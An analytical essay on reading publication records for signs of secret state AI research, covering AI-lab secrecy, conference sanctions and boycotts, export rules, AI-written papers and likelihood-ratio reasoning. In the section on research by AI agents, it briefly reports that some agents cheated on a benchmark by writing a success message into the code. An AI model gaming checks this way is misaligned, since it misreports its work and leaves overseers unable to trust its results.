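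If the group then stops publishing, an estimate based only on papers stays at 50 per cent, however long the gap lasts. The analyst could also treat each year without a paper as evidence, but would need to know how often groups with and without the goal stop publishing. Analysts can't work out those rates from stories like Flerov's, because nobody kept a list of the groups that stopped publishing for other reasons. The IAEA and Pacific Northwest methods mainly help analysts to interpret papers that exist.

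### How far does AI resemble physics in 1940?

Flerov's field was very small. Only two groups in the world were looking for neutrons from fission in early 1939, and a specialist could know nearly everyone who mattered. NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than 25,000 authors. Some narrow AI subjects still have only a few teams, and an expert on one of them might notice a missing reply as Flerov did, but nobody could track the whole field this way.

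Physicists also published in few places. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Breit could therefore stop publication by writing letters, and a reader in Russia could notice the gap by reading a few journals. Similarly, an outsider can watch a large part of AI research on one website, arXiv. But a government that wanted to stop publication could not rely on a few editors, because researchers can also post their work on a company website or a personal page.

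Fission research had a recognisable vocabulary and, by 1942, an obvious military use, so when papers on uranium disappeared, there were few important things their authors could be hiding. But most AI methods have many uses. If papers on planning for groups of robots disappeared, their authors might be working on drones, warehouses or delivery vehicles, or they might have adopted a new method with a different name.

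The silence was especially striking because physicists usually published their work. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, and when Szilard patented his ideas, British physicists suspected that he was after money. Many university researchers in AI still expect to publish almost everything, so an unexplained silence from a university group is at least unusual. Silence from an AI company is less unusual, because a company with a valuable result often has more to gain by keeping it from competitors. In 1939, by contrast, the prospect of a nuclear industry gave Joliot's group a reason to publish quickly, because they feared that they would struggle to raise money if others announced the discoveries first.

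## How does commercial secrecy change the reading?

A group's silence is weaker evidence of a secret state project if many other groups fall silent for commercial reasons. Ten years ago the leading AI companies published much as universities do, so a sudden silence from one of them would have been strange. They still publish a lot, but now withhold much of their central work.

### How the companies became more secretive

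When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Larger companies recruited academics partly by promising they could continue publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT models and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success surprised Google. Semafor reports that leading companies then began telling employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

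People in the industry disagree about the motive for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise. Other observers pointed out that the secrecy began just as the models became worth money.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described tougher internal review and an embargo of up to six months on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing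 the Transformer paper now, according to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process tells researchers early what they can publish, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory can publish that many papers and still withhold the few that competitors most want to read. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, came close to saying this in January 2026, when he said that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

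An embargo lowers a paper count only temporarily, while a ban lowers it for as long as it is in force. Suppose a laboratory finishes 20 papers a month and, from January, holds half of them back for six months. It publishes ten a month until July, when the first delayed papers appear and the monthly count returns to 20. The yearly total falls from 240 to 180 and recovers the next year, although the research never changed. If the laboratory blocked the same papers permanently, the count would stay at ten a month. A fall that lasts several years therefore can't come from a six-month embargo alone, but it could come from a company ban or classification.

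### People who leave, and people who change projects

DeepMind has also become worse at keeping its researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had about 12 arrivals for every departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki's founder notes that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and ITdaily reports that some scientists left directly because of them. But current and former staff also told Nolan about cash offers from competitors, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the figures can't show how much the publication rules contributed.

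Zeki also reports a net loss of specialists in language models and related systems, who made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left in the past year and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But two people joined DeepMind for every one who left, so it would have gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. If DeepMind published fewer papers on language models that year, a shortage of people is unlikely to be the reason.

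A company's decisions can leave a pattern in the publication record that closely resembles the effect of a state's. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within a year, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as nuclear fusion. In the record, the team would seem to abandon a successful topic at about the same time, as it might if a state had recruited it.

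### What the companies disclose now

Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest systems. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41, but this exaggerates the change. Roughly half of the fall comes from four companies scored for the first time, which averaged about 22, compared with about 50 for the other nine. The researchers also made several questions stricter.

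Even so, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while most of the other companies whose scores fell lost fewer than ten. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford University (2025), and British lawmakers criticized Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 report late. Anthropic prepared its own report for the index in 2024 but not in 2025. It still came second among the six companies the index has scored every year.

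Chinese companies publish more about some of their models. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes the model and names the people who worked on it. The models labelled in the AI Index's chart of training data include recent ones from Alibaba and Z.ai, but the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4, from March 2023. Yet DeepSeek scored only 32 in the transparency index and Alibaba 26, although both release open weights, which anyone can download and run. Weights reveal little about how a company chose its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

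The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also keep some models closed while releasing others openly, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). If one of them switched its best model from open to closed, that could be an ordinary business decision.

### Why the paper counts hardly show it

Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. The decline in industry's contribution is therefore less dramatic than these counts suggest, and may mostly be a decline in influential papers that companies write on their own.

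Wider counts show a milder decline. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14 per cent since 2020. Both are shares of a fast-growing total. If the total had doubled, a 14 per cent smaller share would still mean 72 per cent more industry-funded papers.

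Secrecy shows more in what companies publish than in how much they publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research, which they can release with code and data because it no longer gives them an advantage. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, with less attention to problems after release. The study excluded papers on training methods, so it can't show whether those declined.

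A company's paper count is a poor measure of its secrecy. The count can rise while the company withholds its most valuable results, and the resulting change in the topics it publishes on can look like a change in its research. Smaller companies may publish too few papers to track. According to a *Science* article quoted by Roughly Daily, the top AI start-ups barely publish their research.

### Whose record is more exposed?

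Companies produced 24.6 per cent of American AI papers in 2024 and 18 per cent of Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. Government institutions produced 25.1 per cent of the Chinese papers and no more than about 13 per cent of the American ones. These figures leave out papers with unknown affiliations.

Commercial secrecy can distort the American total modestly more than the Chinese one, because company papers make up a larger share of American output. If companies in both countries withheld half of their papers, American output would fall by about 12 per cent and Chinese output by 9 per cent. China still has more company papers, about 8,200 to America's 4,600 when each country's company share is applied to its AI Index total.

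The difference between the countries shrinks further for the most advanced models. Industry produced 91.6 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2025, and the United States and China together accounted for most of them. Commercial secrecy could easily explain a fall in papers on training large language models in either country. A fall in papers from a Chinese government institute would be harder to explain that way, because an institute usually has fewer products to protect than a company does.

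However, the sector labels don't show who can order a group to stop publishing. The government category probably includes civilian research institutes as well as bodies that do defence work. Chinese universities also do defence research, and the state can hire or instruct a private company. An analyst who watched only government institutions would have a cleaner record but might miss much of the most important work.

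### How much is a silence worth?

Whether a silence is good evidence of a secret project depends on how often such silences occur without one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of the silence if there is a secret project by its probability if there is none.

Suppose 1,000 research groups exist and 5 per cent of them, or 50 groups, have joined secret state projects. A project silences a group 60 per cent of the time, so 30 of the 50 stop publishing. If 5 per cent of the other 950 groups also fall silent, that adds about 48. The probability that a silent group has a project is then

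0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39

If 30 per cent of the other groups fall silent, there are 285 of them for the same 30 real cases, and the probability is under 10 per cent. All these rates are invented, but they show how quickly the evidence weakens:

| Share of other groups that fall silent | Silent groups with a project | Silent groups without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a project, given silence |
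|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 48 | 12 | 39% |
| 10% | 30 | 95 | 6 | 24% |
| 30% | 30 | 285 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 30 | 570 | 1 | 5% |

In the last row, silence is equally common with and without a project. Observing it leaves the probability at the original 5 per cent.

The first row might suit university groups that publish nearly everything, and the third might suit company groups after a new publication policy. An analyst who used the first row's rate for a company would think a secret project four times as likely as it is. An outdated rate can cause the same mistake. If an analyst judged company groups in 2026 by how often such groups stopped publishing before ChatGPT came out, commercial secrecy would cause many false alarms.

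The calculation leaves out the possibility that a company group with a secret state project falls silent for commercial reasons. If commercial secrecy silenced 30 per cent of the project groups that state secrecy had not, 72 per cent of project groups would fall silent instead of 60 per cent. The probability in the third row would then rise only to about 11 per cent.

A second silent group may add very little evidence. Suppose two groups have stopped publishing on a subject, and analysts start with a 5 per cent probability that one project has recruited both. If they are university groups whose silences are independent, each with a ratio of 12, the ratios multiply to 144 and raise the probability to 88 per cent. Two independent company groups, each with a ratio of two, would raise it to only 17 per cent. If both groups belonged to the same company and stopped just after it tightened its rules,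 the second silence would be almost certain given the first, so the probability would stay close to the 10 per cent reached after the first silence.

### When company and state motives mix

Some silences have both commercial and state causes, but the calculation assigns each to only one. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about how much to reveal and when. They now restrict access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

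According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement doesn't mention such a request or announce a pause.

The companies have several possible reasons to withhold the findings. Publishing them could help attackers before everyone has switched to safer systems. Competitors could also learn from the methods what the unreleased models can do. Both companies also have reason to cooperate with a government that has already used export controls on AI models. The public record doesn't show that the state has legally forbidden publication, so there is no good basis for calling the work classified.

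A paper count would not have revealed the case either. Someone counting Anthropic's cryptography papers might have seen an increase, but the company's recent papers on lattice cryptography concern a different branch of the subject, and the joint statement says the new weaknesses are unrelated to them. Outsiders learned about the withheld findings from announcements. On 2 December three federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The announcements did not name the affected algorithms.

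In a case like this, an analyst would do better to ask separately who pays for the work, who decides what to publish and who uses the results. Asking whether there is a secret state project is too vague, because the state influenced what the companies disclosed without necessarily commissioning the research or directing the researchers.

In China, the government may give companies another reason to disclose less. A July 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, describes talks between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, closed and open. According to one source, they also discussed treating leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The sources were anonymous, the scope of the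 limits was undecided, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

Limits on access to models would not in themselves stop anyone from publishing papers, but the proposal on leaks might affect the published record more. A company would still decide which of its methods were proprietary, as it does under ordinary commercial secrecy, but the state could punish an employee who disclosed one. Cautious researchers might then stop publishing even harmless results. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all began to cut technical details from their reports in the same month, a common rule would be a plausible explanation, and the cuts would not show that any of them had begun military work.

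### What might separate the motives

Evidence from outside the publication record can help, because a company that hides its methods still has to sell something and recruit people. The following signs are plausible, but none of them is decisive:

| Evidence | More typical of commercial secrecy | More typical of a secret state project |
|---|---|---|
| Products | A related product or feature appears | Nothing related reaches the market |
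| Hiring | Public job adverts, and staff who move to competitors | Security clearance required, and few moves to competitors |
| Customers | Businesses and consumers | Military or security agencies |
| Funding | Investors and sales pay for the growth | State money, or growth without a visible source |

Products are probably the most useful sign of whether DeepMind's secrecy was commercial. It restricted papers about generative AI while Google was releasing new versions of Gemini, so the withheld research had an obvious commercial use. If a company stopped publishing on robot navigation and had released no robot or related software three years later, a commercial explanation would be less convincing, though still possible, because many projects fail and a company can use a method internally without selling it.

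Hiring by competitors also fits the commercial explanation for DeepMind. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the 12 months to August 2026, 60 per cent went to three competitors (25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI). People at leading AI laboratories told Albergotti that staff move so quickly that the companies might as well publish their research. Members of a classified project would probably find it harder to leave for a competitor. But low turnover alone would be weak evidence of such a project, since good pay can also keep people from leaving.

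Customers and funding are harder to interpret. A company can sell a chatbot to the public and a version of the same model to an army, as the Chinese military's contracts with private suppliers suggest. A commercial product explains why the company is secretive but doesn't rule out state work. State investment is also common in Chinese technology companies that have no secret projects. If Beijing restricted who may fund AI start-ups, foreign investors might leave many companies at once, and their absence would no longer distinguish one company from another.

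Good outside evidence can still be more informative than the silence itself. Suppose a related product appears within two years for 80 per cent of groups without a secret project but only 20 per cent of groups with one. For the company group with a 9.5 per cent probability of a secret project, that probability falls to about 3 per cent if a product appears in that time and rises to about 30 per cent if none does. The higher figure would justify a closer look at the group's customers and funding.

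## What else moves volume, venue and authorship?

Conference rules, visas, political pressure and AI writing tools can change how many papers a group publishes, where it publishes them and whose names appear on them. An analyst could mistake these changes for signs of secret work, or fail to notice secret work because of them.

### A sanctions rule and a boycott

The NeurIPS rule against papers from organisations under US sanctions appeared in the conference's 2026 handbook on 23 March that year. It barred peer review as well as publication, according to Caixin Global. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool, which covered dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, The Wire China reports.

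Two days later the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional body, asked Chinese computer scientists not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026). Chinese universities use that list when they decide on promotions. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the largest body of its kind in China, stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST added that applicants for its projects could no longer present NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements.

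The same day, NeurIPS (2026) apologised. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said the tool covered far more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. The rule now applies only to the Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). CAST kept its measures in place.

Those measures are narrower than a boycott, because they apply only to CAST's own projects and CAST still recognises a paper's influence if a Chinese national society has evaluated it fairly. But a Chinese scientist who had helped to run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit, because submitting might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. SJTU's list of conference deadlines, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, gives 6 May as the due date for papers,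 so authors had less than six weeks after the apology to decide whether to submit.

A boycott moves papers away from international venues, as redirected or partly secret work might. It could also hide such work, because nobody would be surprised if a laboratory skipped NeurIPS that year. To distinguish the two, an analyst can check where else the same authors publish. A team that boycotts NeurIPS can still post its paper on arXiv immediately, or submit it to AAAI in July or ICLR in September, but it could do none of these if the work were classified.

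Sanctions sometimes keep a paper out of a conference. ICLR, another leading AI conference, accepted a paper for an oral presentation, then rejected it because the authors' Russian institute was under US sanctions, according to Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*. Content rules can also keep papers out. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook excludes research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, so the lack of such papers at the conference is not evidence that a state has classified them.

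### Did China's share of NeurIPS papers fall?

Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2026 yet. Sokolov and Kogan (2026) put the number of main-track papers at 7,896 in *NeurIPS 2026*, an article for the cloud company Nebius, but don't divide them by country. The 2025 conference accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS (2025), so the total grew by 49 per cent.

That growth makes a collapse in Chinese papers unlikely. Suppose each paper belongs to one country and China had 40 per cent of them in 2025, close to its share of authors in Carnegie China's sample. China would have had about 2,100 papers and the rest of the world about 3,200. If China's output had halved, other countries would have had to more than double theirs in a year. A smaller effect is quite possible. If papers from other countries grew by 60 per cent, China's share would have fallen to about 36 per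 cent, and we could not tell from the total.

Anyone who tries to measure the change needs a consistent baseline. ICLR 2026 took place in April, but its authors had submitted their papers before the dispute. Its Chinese share depends heavily on the method:

| Papers at ICLR 2026 | Mainland China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One credit per institution on each paper, 50 largest institutions | 44% | 32% |
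| Fractional counting by institution | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| Affiliations on poster papers | about 40% | about 30% |
| Affiliations on oral papers | about 30% | about 40% |

The first two rows come from the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) and the last two from AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). An analyst who compared 44 per cent at ICLR with 28 per cent at NeurIPS could wrongly report a boycott. AI World also changed its method between conferences, using the affiliations in authors' OpenReview profiles for NeurIPS 2025 and those printed on the papers for ICLR 2026.

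The better test is to compare China's share of papers at NeurIPS 2025 and 2026, using the same counting rule for both years, and then do the same for ICLR 2026 and 2027. Papers for ICLR 2027 were due in September 2026, after the dispute. If China's share fell at NeurIPS but not at ICLR, a boycott is the likely cause. If it fell at both, the analyst should look for a cause that affects more than one conference.

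Counts by topic also need to be compared across countries. Sokolov and Kogan searched the abstracts of accepted papers and found that chain-of-thought and test-time scaling, two ways of making models reason for longer, each lost about 40 per cent of their share between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December. Part of that may reflect differences between the two conferences. But interest in a topic can fade within months, and an analyst who looked only at Chinese papers might mistake the decline for a withdrawal by Chinese researchers. If the topic's share fell just as much in papers from other countries, a change in fashion is a better explanation.

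### A lower rating and refused visas

The CCF lowered its rating of IJCAI, a broad AI conference, from A to B before the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, Germany. Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the ratings.

The evidence for that is incomplete. Leiphone doesn't give the Chinese total for 2025 or the date of the downgrade. Chinese submissions could have fallen from a higher number, and some authors may have submitted before they knew about the new rating. Still, with 4,000 submissions, there was clearly no mass withdrawal.

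If a rating did drive authors away, researchers at many universities and in many subjects would move to other venues at the same time, probably to conferences that still had an A. There is no reason to expect the effects of a secrecy order to follow the CCF's ratings.

Visas had a more obvious effect. China had 669 registered participants, two more than Germany and the most of any country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer at the venue. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said that visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. The conference had still accepted 541 Chinese papers, so Chinese researchers would have appeared to be withdrawing only to someone who counted attendees instead of papers. A ban on publication would have reduced both counts.

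### Fear of scrutiny

Chinese and American researchers may also stop working together because they fear the consequences. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. Zhang sees two networks forming, one centred on each country.

Several causes have probably contributed to the decline. American scientists told The Wire China about visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Reuters reports that Washington has imposed sanctions on hundreds of Chinese universities and companies. A professor at an American public university, whose research is all public, described being very careful around Chinese colleagues to avoid attracting attention.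 The pandemic also stopped most travel soon after the 2019 peak, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the decline comes from fear.

Losing foreign co-authors can be a sign of classified work, but it can also result from fear of American scrutiny. An analyst can test for the second explanation by looking at partners in other countries. Suppose a Chinese laboratory writes ten papers a year with Americans and ten with researchers in Britain and Singapore. If the papers with Americans fall to two and the others stay at ten, American pressure is a likely explanation. If both fall to zero and the laboratory also stops publishing its own papers on the subject, classification becomes more plausible.

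Sanctions can also change the names on a paper while the collaboration continues. According to The Wire China, the March rule appeared to exclude researchers who co-wrote papers with sanctioned organisations, as well as the organisations themselves. That would have given a university a reason to leave a sanctioned company's engineers off a joint paper. The company would then seem to have withdrawn from open research, and the university would seem to be working alone. If the team had already posted a preprint, comparing its author list with the published paper's might show who was missing.

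### The incentives in China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

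The exemption gives a company that wants to sell abroad a reason to publish, because the controls may no longer cover a method once it has appeared in a paper. But it also gives officials who want to keep control of a method a reason to block its publication. Cautious researchers might also hold back new work until they know whether publishing it could count as an export.

The first incentive could produce a burst of papers followed by a drop that looks like a withdrawal from publishing but isn't one. Suppose a laboratory normally posts ten papers a month. It posts 20 in December by bringing forward five papers each from January and February, then posts the remaining five in each of those months. February's output is 75 per cent lower than December's, although the three-month total is still 30.

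The second incentive could cause a real and lasting fall without any secret project. It would affect the listed technologies at many institutions, including companies with no military customers, but not other AI subjects. An analyst can therefore compare listed with unlisted subjects over at least a year. If only two or three institutes stop publishing on a listed technology, the export rules are a weaker explanation.

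### Papers written by machines

AI also makes papers quicker to write. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS required that people write most of the text themselves. The track's organisers checked compliance with software from Pangram, a company that detects AI-generated text. It divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and gives the percentage that it judges to be AI-generated. NeurIPS (2026) reports how many papers scored at least 50 per cent:

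| NeurIPS track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Datasets and evaluations, about 1,000 papers each year | 5.6% | 43.7% |

As a check, the organisers ran the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT came out, and none scored that high. But the percentages depend on the settings. When the organisers used passages of about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent.

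These figures show how many authors used AI to write, but not how many extra papers AI produced. Some authors probably used it to polish or translate studies they would have published anyway. NeurIPS submissions had already risen from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). AI-heavy papers were still rare in the datasets track that year, so other causes must explain much of the earlier growth.

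Any extra papers could hide a withdrawal. Suppose a group of 30 people publishes 20 papers a year and half of them join a secret project. If the other 15 use AI to publish twice as much, the total stays at 20. A count of the people named on the papers would show the loss, unless the remaining members added absent colleagues as authors.

Conferences have responded with limits that can instead make a country appear to be withdrawing when it is not. The position-paper track rejected 178 of its 969 submissions without review and asked for proof that another 123 were their authors' own work. If researchers who write English as a second language rely more on AI, such a rule would affect some countries more than others. In the organisers' tests, the software flagged none of the clearly permitted uses, such as proofreading, but the organisers classed translation as a borderline case.

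Since October 2025, arXiv has accepted position papers and review articles in computer science only after a journal or conference has accepted them. A rejected position paper may therefore also be missing from arXiv, where an analyst would normally look for it. To rule out secrecy, the analyst can check whether the same authors are still publishing ordinary research papers, which arXiv accepts without prior peer review.

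IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for each paper an author submits beyond the first, and the money helps to pay reviewers. Leiphone reports that the share of submissions whose authors had no other paper at the conference rose from 25 to 40 per cent. No corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, whereas eight or more had not been unusual in earlier years. A professor who went from eight papers to four might seem to be withdrawing, so the analyst should first count that professor's papers at all venues.

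### Companies and models as authors

Some papers no longer name the people who did the work. In mathematics, OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, so the practice may not spread to universities.

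Where the practice of signing papers with only a company's name does spread, it could look exactly like a whole team that has stopped publishing at once. Suppose ten mathematicians at a company published 20 papers under their own names last year, and this year the company publishes 20 under its name alone. The company's output is unchanged, but an analyst who tracks the ten people would see all of them stop publishing. The analyst could tell the real reason from the company's continuing papers on the same subject, because those would have stopped too if the state had classified the work.

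If a paper lists Claude as its only author and names no institution, a tracker can't assign it to a country. A database might also treat Claude as one very productive researcher, or merge its papers with those of a person with the same name. Anyone counting researchers would have to remove such records first.

### Research by AI agents

AI can also do part of the research. One NeurIPS 2026 paper, Embedded Arena, had AI agents fit image-recognition software onto small chips. The agents installed each version, measured how well it worked and tried again. Sokolov and Kogan report that on one chip, the best agent scored 18.03 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 14.15 for a human expert. Some agents cheated, for example by writing a success message into the code, so people still had to check the results.

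As AI agents take over more research work, the number of papers will become a poorer guide to the number of researchers. A laboratory could move 20 of its 30 people to a secret project and keep publishing as before, with agents doing the experiments. A company with no secret project could also cut its staff and publish just as much.

The number of authors per paper varies by subject. Sokolov and Kogan found that 21 per cent of NeurIPS 2026 papers about AI agents had at least ten authors, compared with 7 per cent of all papers at the conference. A laboratory that started working on agents might therefore seem to have grown when it had only formed larger teams.

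Data on computing could help explain how a laboratory keeps up its output with fewer people. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to report the computing resources they used, although part of the form is optional. If a laboratory publishes as much as before with a third of the people and far more computing, agents probably did some of the work. The analyst would still need CVs to find out where the other 20 people went.

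## How should a suspicious change be checked and used?

An analyst can check for most of these ordinary causes with little effort, and should do so before considering secrecy. In an invented example, thirty people at a Chinese university work on planning routes for teams of robots, a subject with uses in warehouses and in drone warfare. In December 2026, an analyst notices that a tracker shows 25 papers by the group on this subject in 2024 and 10 in 2025, a fall of 60 per cent.

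### Deciding what would end the inquiry

The analyst first writes down which results would close the case. Without such a list, it is easy to dismiss every ordinary explanation as a cover story and keep looking until something seems suspicious. The analyst will stop if any of these turns out to be true:

- Missing records account for at least two-thirds of the fall.
- Output at similar groups fell by nearly as much, within ten percentage points.
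- At least four-fifths of the people who stopped publishing are doing other open research or have ordinary jobs.
- Nothing new has emerged by the end of 2027.

### From 30 people to five

The easiest check is for faults in the data. The analyst takes the counts for both years from the same release of the database, then searches arXiv, conference websites and the group's own page for papers that the tracker lacks. The analyst finds three more papers from 2025 and one from 2024, all with garbled affiliations. With these included, the count falls from 26 papers to 13, or by 50 per cent. If the analyst had searched only for missing 2025 papers, the fall would have looked smaller than it was.

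Next, the analyst picks twenty groups for comparison, ten at other Chinese universities and ten abroad, before looking at their 2025 figures. All of them published about as much on the subject in 2024. Output fell by 20 per cent in both sets, so the subject is probably losing popularity everywhere. A fall only in China would have suggested a national cause, such as a boycott or a change in funding.

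At that rate the group should have published about 21 papers in 2025. If papers appear independently, a group that averages 21 a year will publish 13 or fewer in about one year in 20 by chance. The apparent collapse could therefore be due to chance, especially if the analyst found this group by scanning hundreds. But 50 per cent is well beyond 20 per cent, so the case stays open under the rules.

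The analyst then looks for papers by the 30 people in other subjects and languages. A search for their names in Chinese characters finds one robot-planning paper in a Chinese journal in 2024 and four in 2025.

| Papers by the 30 people | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot planning, as the tracker shows it | 25 | 10 |
| Robot planning, with missing records added | 26 | 13 |
| Robot planning, with Chinese journals added | 27 | 17 |
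| Other subjects | 14 | 19 |
| All subjects | 41 | 36 |

Their total output has fallen by only 12 per cent. But one professor's team of five worked on ten of the robot-planning papers in 2024 and has published nothing on any subject since. The other 25 people wrote 17 papers on robot planning in each year, so the team of five accounts for all of the remaining fall.

### Employers, contracts and computers

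The university's website no longer lists the professor. Company filings show that the professor and two other team members own shares in a start-up, founded in January 2025, that sells software for warehouse robots. A fourth member lists the start-up as an employer on a CV. Four of the five now have an ordinary job, so the analyst closes the case. The fifth remains unexplained, but the rules allow for that because people often leave research without a public trace.

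If the filings had shown nothing, the analyst would have looked for evidence of funding and equipment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) rates procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to collect and of medium value for detection. The paper is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, so its rating is only a rough guide here. A contract or grant for military robot planning would show that someone was paying for such work, though perhaps not this team's.

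A new computing centre would also be a clue, but five people may not need one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites with the capacity of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because such large cooling plants are unusual on buildings of that size. That threshold comes from a single open study. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. Finding no computing centre is therefore some evidence against a project to train very large models, but almost none against a small research team.

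### Combining the evidence

Suppose the start-up didn't exist and the analyst had found three things: the team had stopped publishing, it had lost its foreign co-authors, and its university had won a contract from a defence institute for work on robot planning. The analyst starts with a 5 per cent chance of a secret project, which is odds of 1 to 19, and gives the findings likelihood ratios of 3, 3 and 4. Multiplying the starting odds by all three ratios gives odds of 36 to 19, or a probability of 65 per cent.

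That is too high, because a team that publishes nothing can't have co-authors. The second finding follows automatically from the first and adds no information, so its ratio should be 1. The correct odds are 12 to 19, or 39 per cent. The general rule for two findings, A and B, is

odds after A and B = starting odds × ratio for A × ratio for B among cases that already show A

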